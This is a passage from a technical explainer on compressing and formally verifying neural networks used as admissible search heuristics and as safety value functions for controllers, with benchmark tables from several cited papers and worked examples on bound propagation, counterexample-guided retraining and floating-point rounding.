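A program can also store a list of the states whose values the network overestimates. Li trained ordinary squared-error networks on four tables for the 24 puzzle, each with 127.5 million entries. Rounding the outputs down left between 39 and 670 overestimates per table, so a list of a few kilobytes would make each network admissible. Scaling the outputs down until none was too high worked much worse, reducing the average value on one of these tables from 2.08 to 0.008. A list is less suitable for TopSpin, a puzzle about sorting a ring of 16 tokens by reversing four neighbours at a time.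 Rounding left 21 million overestimates there, and at five bytes each, the list would take up about 106 MB, a fifth of the size of the original table.

### Memory and search time

The networks take up about a hundredth of the memory of the original tables. Li and colleagues compared them with tables of similar size, made by merging neighbouring entries and keeping the lowest value. Every heuristic below is admissible, so a higher average is generally better. For the sliding puzzles, the averages show how much each heuristic adds to Manhattan distance.

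| Table | Original size | Original average | Merged table | Lowered threshold | Two networks | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 puzzle, six tiles | 128 MB | 2.08 | 1.72 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| 15 puzzle, tiles 1–7 | 58 MB | 3.91 | 2.08 | 1.79 | 2.84 | 2.46 |
| 15 puzzle, tiles 8–15 | 519 MB | 3.97 | 1.65 | 2.34 | 1.85 | 2.51 |
| TopSpin, eight tokens | 519 MB | 9.14 | 6.99 | 6.86 | 6.05 | 5.89 |

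No method was best throughout. On TopSpin, the merged table beat all the networks until further compression to less than 0.3 MB, when two networks did better, with an average of 5.77 compared with 5.64 for a merged table. The result for both methods on tiles 8 to 15 used 6.3 MB, about a fifth more than the merged table.

Li and colleagues measured search time on 100 standard instances of the 15 puzzle. Their version of A* collects new states in a queue so that a graphics processor can evaluate up to 1,000 at once. It evaluates every state in the queue before moving on to states with a higher f, so its solutions remain optimal.

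| Heuristic | States explored, on average | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, one state at a time | 102,310 | 175.6 s |
| Networks, up to 1,000 states at a time | 109,886 | 2.9 s |
| Merged tables | 856,749 | 3 s |
| Original tables | 12,325 | 0.03 s |

Search with the networks explored about an eighth as many states as search with the merged tables, but took almost as long. Search with the original tables was about 100 times as fast as either, so compression makes sense only when the original tables do not fit in memory.

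The largest tables would benefit most from compression, but they are also the hardest to learn. Li estimates that a single training pass over a three-terabyte table would take more than 3,000 hours. At 100 passes, as used for many of the smaller networks, training would take 34 years on one graphics processor. The network also loses the guarantee if its estimates exceed the table's values, so enumeration can compress a known bound, but a tighter bound requires a different kind of proof.

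### A condition on single steps

The true cost-to-go h* is unknown for most states of a large problem, so a solver cannot compare a network with it. However, the solver can check two conditions that do not mention h*:

h(goal) = 0, and h(s) ≤ c(s,s') + h(s') for every step from s to s'.

The second condition is consistency. As shown earlier, summing the consistency inequality along a lowest-cost path to the goal gives h(s) ≤ h*(s), so a heuristic that satisfies both conditions is admissible.

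In the two-route graph from earlier, the network's estimate at A was 6 and the road from A to the goal cost 3. The check fails on that road because 6 > 3 + 0, and the solver finds the error without computing any shortest path.

An admissible heuristic can be inconsistent, so failing a consistency check does not prove that an estimate is too high. This is a problem for neural networks because their outputs tend to fluctuate between neighbouring states, which can make them fail the check even when no estimate is too high.

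Scaling can repair small violations. If the solver proves that the estimate never falls by more than 1.1 times the cost of a step, dividing every estimate by 1.1 makes the heuristic consistent but lowers it by 9%. If the output at the goal is not zero, the program can subtract that output from every estimate without changing the differences between estimates.

On a Rubik's Cube, each of the 12 quarter turns rearranges the network's inputs. The solver therefore has to check, for each turn, whether the turn lowers the estimate by more than 1 for any arrangement s. Ruling this out for all 12 turns would cover all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, but each check may still take far too long.

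### The matching condition for safety values

A safety value function has a similar test. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use it for a fixed controller. With the signs used earlier, where l(x) is negative inside the failure set and V(x) ≥ 0 marks a state as safe, the conditions are:

- If V(x) ≥ 0, then l(x) ≥ 0.
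- If V(x) ≥ 0, then V(x') ≥ 0, where x' is the next state under the controller.

Suppose the system starts in a state with V ≥ 0. By the second condition, V is also at least zero at every later state. By the first condition, none of these states is in the failure set. The next state must also lie inside the range the solver has searched, because the proof covers only that range.

The car that can brake at 1 m/s² has a safety value of d − v²/2 at speed v and distance d from a wall. Suppose a network outputs d − 0.4v² instead. At 1.5 m/s and 0.9 metres, its output is zero, which marks the state as safe, but the true value is −0.225. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the speed is 1.4 m/s and the distance is 0.755 metres, so the output falls to −0.029. The second condition fails at this step, 0.7 seconds before the car would reach the wall.

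V can satisfy these conditions without being accurate. A network that marks only a few slow states as safe can pass, and so can one that marks none. As with the heuristic h = 0, a valid proof does not make the bound useful, so the size of the safe region must be measured separately.

A check on discrete steps also leaves out what happens between them. At 1.5 m/s, a car travels 15 cm in a tenth of a second. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, avoid this gap with a condition on the rate of change. At every state marked as safe, some permitted control must satisfy

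dV/dt + α(V) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. V may fall while it is positive, but at V = 0 some control must stop it from falling further. Full braking keeps d − v²/2 constant, so the car's true safety value satisfies the condition. To check it for a network, the solver needs bounds on the network's slopes as well as on its outputs.

### How a solver checks a network

Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for problems that combine linear inequalities with yes-or-no decisions, can represent such a network exactly. If a unit's input y is known to lie between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, its output z satisfies

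z ≥ y, z ≥ 0, z ≤ y − ℓ(1 − b), z ≤ u·b,

where b is 0 or 1. Setting b to 1 forces z = y, and setting it to 0 forces z = 0. The solver then looks for a state with V(x) ≥ 0 and V(x') ≤ 0. If no such state exists, it has proved the second safety condition. If it finds one, the state is a counterexample, apart from the rare case where both values are exactly zero.

The number of combinations can be very large. Yang and colleagues use value networks with 64 ReLU units, and for most nonlinear systems another 64 units predict the next state. The second condition uses the value network twice, so the solver must make at least 192 yes-or-no decisions, with up to 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. Branch and bound can discard most of these in groups, but the time needed still varies widely.

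Bound propagation replaces the exact problem with a simpler one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses this method. To prove that a function F is positive over a box of states, the program places straight lines above and below each curved or bent part of F. It then works backwards through the network, combining these lines into one linear lower bound on F. The minimum of this bound over the box is easy to calculate, and if it is above zero, F is positive throughout the box.

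For x between −1 and 1, the function F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2 has a true minimum of 0.2, at x = 0. Using zero as the lower line for the ReLU gives F(x) ≥ −0.5x + 0.2, which falls to −0.3 at x = 1, so this bound doesn't prove that F is never negative. The program can then split the range at zero. The ReLU is exactly zero on the left half and exactly x on the right half, so both halves give a lower bound of 0.2, which completes the proof. Using 0.5x as the lower line would also have given 0.2, without splitting.

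This is another use of branch and bound, in which the program uses a valid lower bound to decide which boxes it can discard. A loose bound leads to more splitting or an answer of "unknown", but not to a false proof. The program uses the network's slopes to look for a counterexample before trying a proof, since one violation makes a proof impossible.

A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The method also works with multiplication, sines and smooth network units. Vertovec and colleagues use a related method to verify larger networks than general-purpose logic solvers could handle. The remaining problem is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If the program had to split every variable into ten parts, it would need a million boxes for six variables and 10¹³ for thirteen.

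The faster method is not always better. Yang and colleagues use mixed-integer programming because they think advanced verifiers do worse on small networks with few inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues argue that mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. The two views are compatible because they concern networks of different sizes.

### Training on counterexamples

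An ordinary trained network usually fails the check, so Yang and colleagues combine verification with training:

1. Train the value network on random states, as DeepReach does, by reducing its error in the safety equation.
2. Search for counterexamples from many starting points at once, using the network's slopes, and retrain on those found.
3. When this search repeatedly finds nothing, run the mixed-integer solver.
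4. If the solver finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop.

The quick search runs before the solver because the solver is slower and returns only one counterexample at a time. An ordinary search tends to get stuck near the edge of the safe region, because the direction that increases the violation also leads out of the region. Yang and colleagues redirect the search along the edge.

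Retraining also tends to shrink the safe region. A network can remove a counterexample by marking the state where it occurs and neighbouring states as unsafe, and repeated corrections may leave no safe region. To counter this, training encourages the network to include any state outside the failure set from which the system enters the current safe region in one step.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Cersyve-9, their set of nine control tasks, using a desktop processor. The last column gives the share of truly safe states that the verified network marks as safe, estimated from 100-step simulations.

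| Task | Variables | Retraining time | Solver runs | Time for final proof | Safe states recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (position and speed) | 2 | 29 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 1 | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 175 s | 1 | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 4 | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 4 | 55 s | 1 | 2.9 s | 91% |
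| Pole on a cart | 4 | 83 s | 1 | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 322 s | 4 | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 2 | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 40% |

A search that finds no violations does not prove that there are none. With the robot arm, the quick search handed over to the solver 15 times after repeatedly finding no violations, and the solver still found a counterexample in 14 of those cases.

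A proof with more variables can take less time than one with fewer. The arm's six-variable proof took 5.5 seconds because its equations of motion are linear, while the cart's four-variable proof took almost three minutes. Proof time rises roughly in proportion to the number of linear pieces in the networks. An extra training penalty reduced that number by making neighbouring states more likely to activate the same ReLU units. Without this penalty, the quadrotor task exceeded the two-hour limit.

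The technique for keeping the region large mattered just as much. Without it, the verified region contained 1.4% of the safe states for the cart and none for the arm. Even with it, the verified regions for these two tasks leave out about 60% of the safe states, so a filter based on them would intervene far more often than necessary.

According to Yang and colleagues, most earlier methods handled fewer than four variables. Some handled four to eight, but only for systems whose variables are successive derivatives of a single quantity. Others verified six-variable models of a humanoid robot and a quadrotor, but training took hours and the safe regions were small. The conformal certificates described earlier, which give statistical guarantees rather than proofs, covered systems with 13 and 40 variables, so the choice between the two approaches depends partly on the size of the system.

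### Certifying one state while the system runs

A program that cannot verify the whole safe region may still be able to certify the states it reaches. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems that must reach a target without entering a failure set. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input.

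The program first simulates the learned controller from the current state, without disturbances, and records its control inputs. It then bounds how far the real system could drift from this path if it repeated the same inputs. Suppose the starting state is uncertain by up to ε, one step multiplies an existing difference by at most L, and a disturbance adds at most D per step. After t steps, the difference is at most

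Δₜ = Lᵗ·ε + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)·D.

If the simulated path stays more than Δₜ from the failure set at every step and ends far enough inside the target, every possible path is safe. The proof does not use the learned safety value. Training only produces a controller that is likely to pass this check, much as a network in focal search only suggests which state to explore.

With ε = 5 cm, L = 1.1 and D = 1 cm, the difference is at most 53 cm after 15 steps but 2.5 metres after 30, so such certificates become weak over long periods. Li, Lee and colleagues also describe a slower method that solves a series of convex optimization problems and usually gives tighter limits. Both methods can run about ten times a second.

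The certificates were tested on a 12-variable drone race with a 15-step lookahead and a 10-variable highway simulation with a 30-step lookahead. From random states that the learned value function marked as safe, the controller reached the target safely in 88.9% of simulated drone runs and 99.2% of highway runs. From certified states, it succeeded in every run of both tests.

The researchers also flew real drones from 50 certified starting states. A few drones crashed because of a low battery or a motion-tracking failure, and the researchers excluded these flights as outliers. With working equipment, flights from all 50 states succeeded. This is consistent with the certificate, which allows for unexpected acceleration by the other drone of up to 0.1 m/s². A user estimating the overall risk of a crash would also have to count battery failures.

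A failed check means only that the program has not proved the state safe, so it needs a proven fallback. Each certificate comes with a list of control inputs that leads the system safely to the target. Before taking a new action, the program can check whether it can certify every state the action might lead to. If it can, it takes the action and stores the new list. If not, it applies the next input from the old list, which still works. The system must start in a certified state, and the guarantee ends when the system reaches the target unless another controller can keep it safe there.

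A verified safety value function allows the same arrangement indefinitely. Yang and colleagues describe a filter that lets an ordinary controller act only if the next state will be in the verified region. Otherwise, the controller from the proof takes over and keeps the system in the region, which it can do because of the second safety condition. The ordinary controller can be any program, including one that is still learning.

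A search can also use the network's estimate in states where it has been proved not to exceed h*, and fall back on Manhattan distance in all others. The combination is admissible but may be inconsistent, so the search must be able to reopen states.

### Rounding in the deployed network

A proof applies to one calculation, and the deployed program may perform a slightly different one. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. The processor, software library and batch size can affect the order in which a network adds its numbers.

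In the example with q = 1.63×10⁻¹⁸, the second state has no margin, because the threshold equals the total probability of the values 0 and 1. If rounding lowers that total even slightly, the output rises from 1 to 2, which is too high. Li and colleagues write that "the computations are deterministic, so there is no danger of losing admissibility". That is true if the deployed program repeats the check's calculation exactly. But they also ran their networks on different processors and with batches of 1 to 1,000 states, and changing the processor or the batch size could alter the rounding.

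The threshold's size also causes a problem if someone compresses the network. In the common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6×10⁻⁸, so a probability of 1.63×10⁻¹⁸ becomes zero. The second state's output would then be 2 for any positive threshold. Even in a format that can store such small numbers, the program must add the probabilities from the lowest value upwards, because subtracting the probabilities of the higher values from 1 would lose the remainder.

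A margin can solve the problem. In the two-state example, lowering q from 1.63×10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻²⁰ leaves both outputs unchanged and protects the second state against a hundredfold error in its probability, though other entries in the table might lose a little accuracy. Alternatively, the developer can repeat the full check with the deployed program, on the same hardware and with the same settings. One training pass over 519 million entries took 39 minutes, and a check needs less computation than a training pass.

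Solvers round too, and they accept small violations of their constraints. Yang and colleagues note that this can make a solver report a counterexample where none exists, so the network has to satisfy each condition by some margin. Conversely, if rounding makes the calculated range of a ReLU unit's input too narrow, the solver may exclude a real counterexample.

A small tolerance has different effects in search and control. If a solver allows each step on a Rubik's Cube to violate consistency by 10⁻⁶, the errors add up to at most 0.000026 over 26 quarter turns. Possible solution lengths for a given position differ by at least 2, so a smaller overestimate cannot change the length of the solution, and the guarantee survives in a search that reopens states. Safety values have no such gap, so the solver should prove that V(x') is at least some small positive number, such as 0.001, as Le and Ngo's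 landmark program lowers its bounds to allow for rounding. For the car, this margin would take up a millimetre of space.

### Errors in the model and changes after the proof

Errors in the model are usually much larger than rounding errors. Yang and colleagues' solver requires piecewise linear functions, so they used trained networks to approximate nonlinear equations of motion and nonlinear safety limits, including the distance to a round obstacle. The proofs therefore apply to approximate models of the robots and, in some tasks, to obstacles of slightly the wrong shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave it to future work. The mismatch does not affect a comparison of verification methods, but a real robot could leave the verified region.

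If the model's error has a known bound, the proof can allow for it. Suppose the predicted next position may be wrong by up to 2 cm, and V changes by at most 1.5 for each metre of movement. The solver must then prove that V is at least 0.03 at the predicted state, so that it cannot be negative at the real one. The error bound must hold for every state in the region, so an average error from a test set is not enough. A conformal bound would turn the proof back into a statistical guarantee.

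Bound propagation can avoid part of this problem by working directly with the original equations. It cannot show that those equations describe the real system, so a larger solver or a tighter bound would not expose an error such as ignoring ice on the road.

Retraining also ends the guarantee, even if it makes the network more accurate on average. A new pattern-database network needs a new threshold, because a single changed entry can determine the threshold. In control, the proof covers a value network together with a particular controller, so changing either requires a new proof. A system that learns during use can keep running the last verified version while a copy trains, and switch only when the copy passes verification. The final proofs on Cersyve-9 took between half a second and about five minutes, which is short enough to repeat after each update, but a retrained network may need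 several more rounds of correction before it passes.
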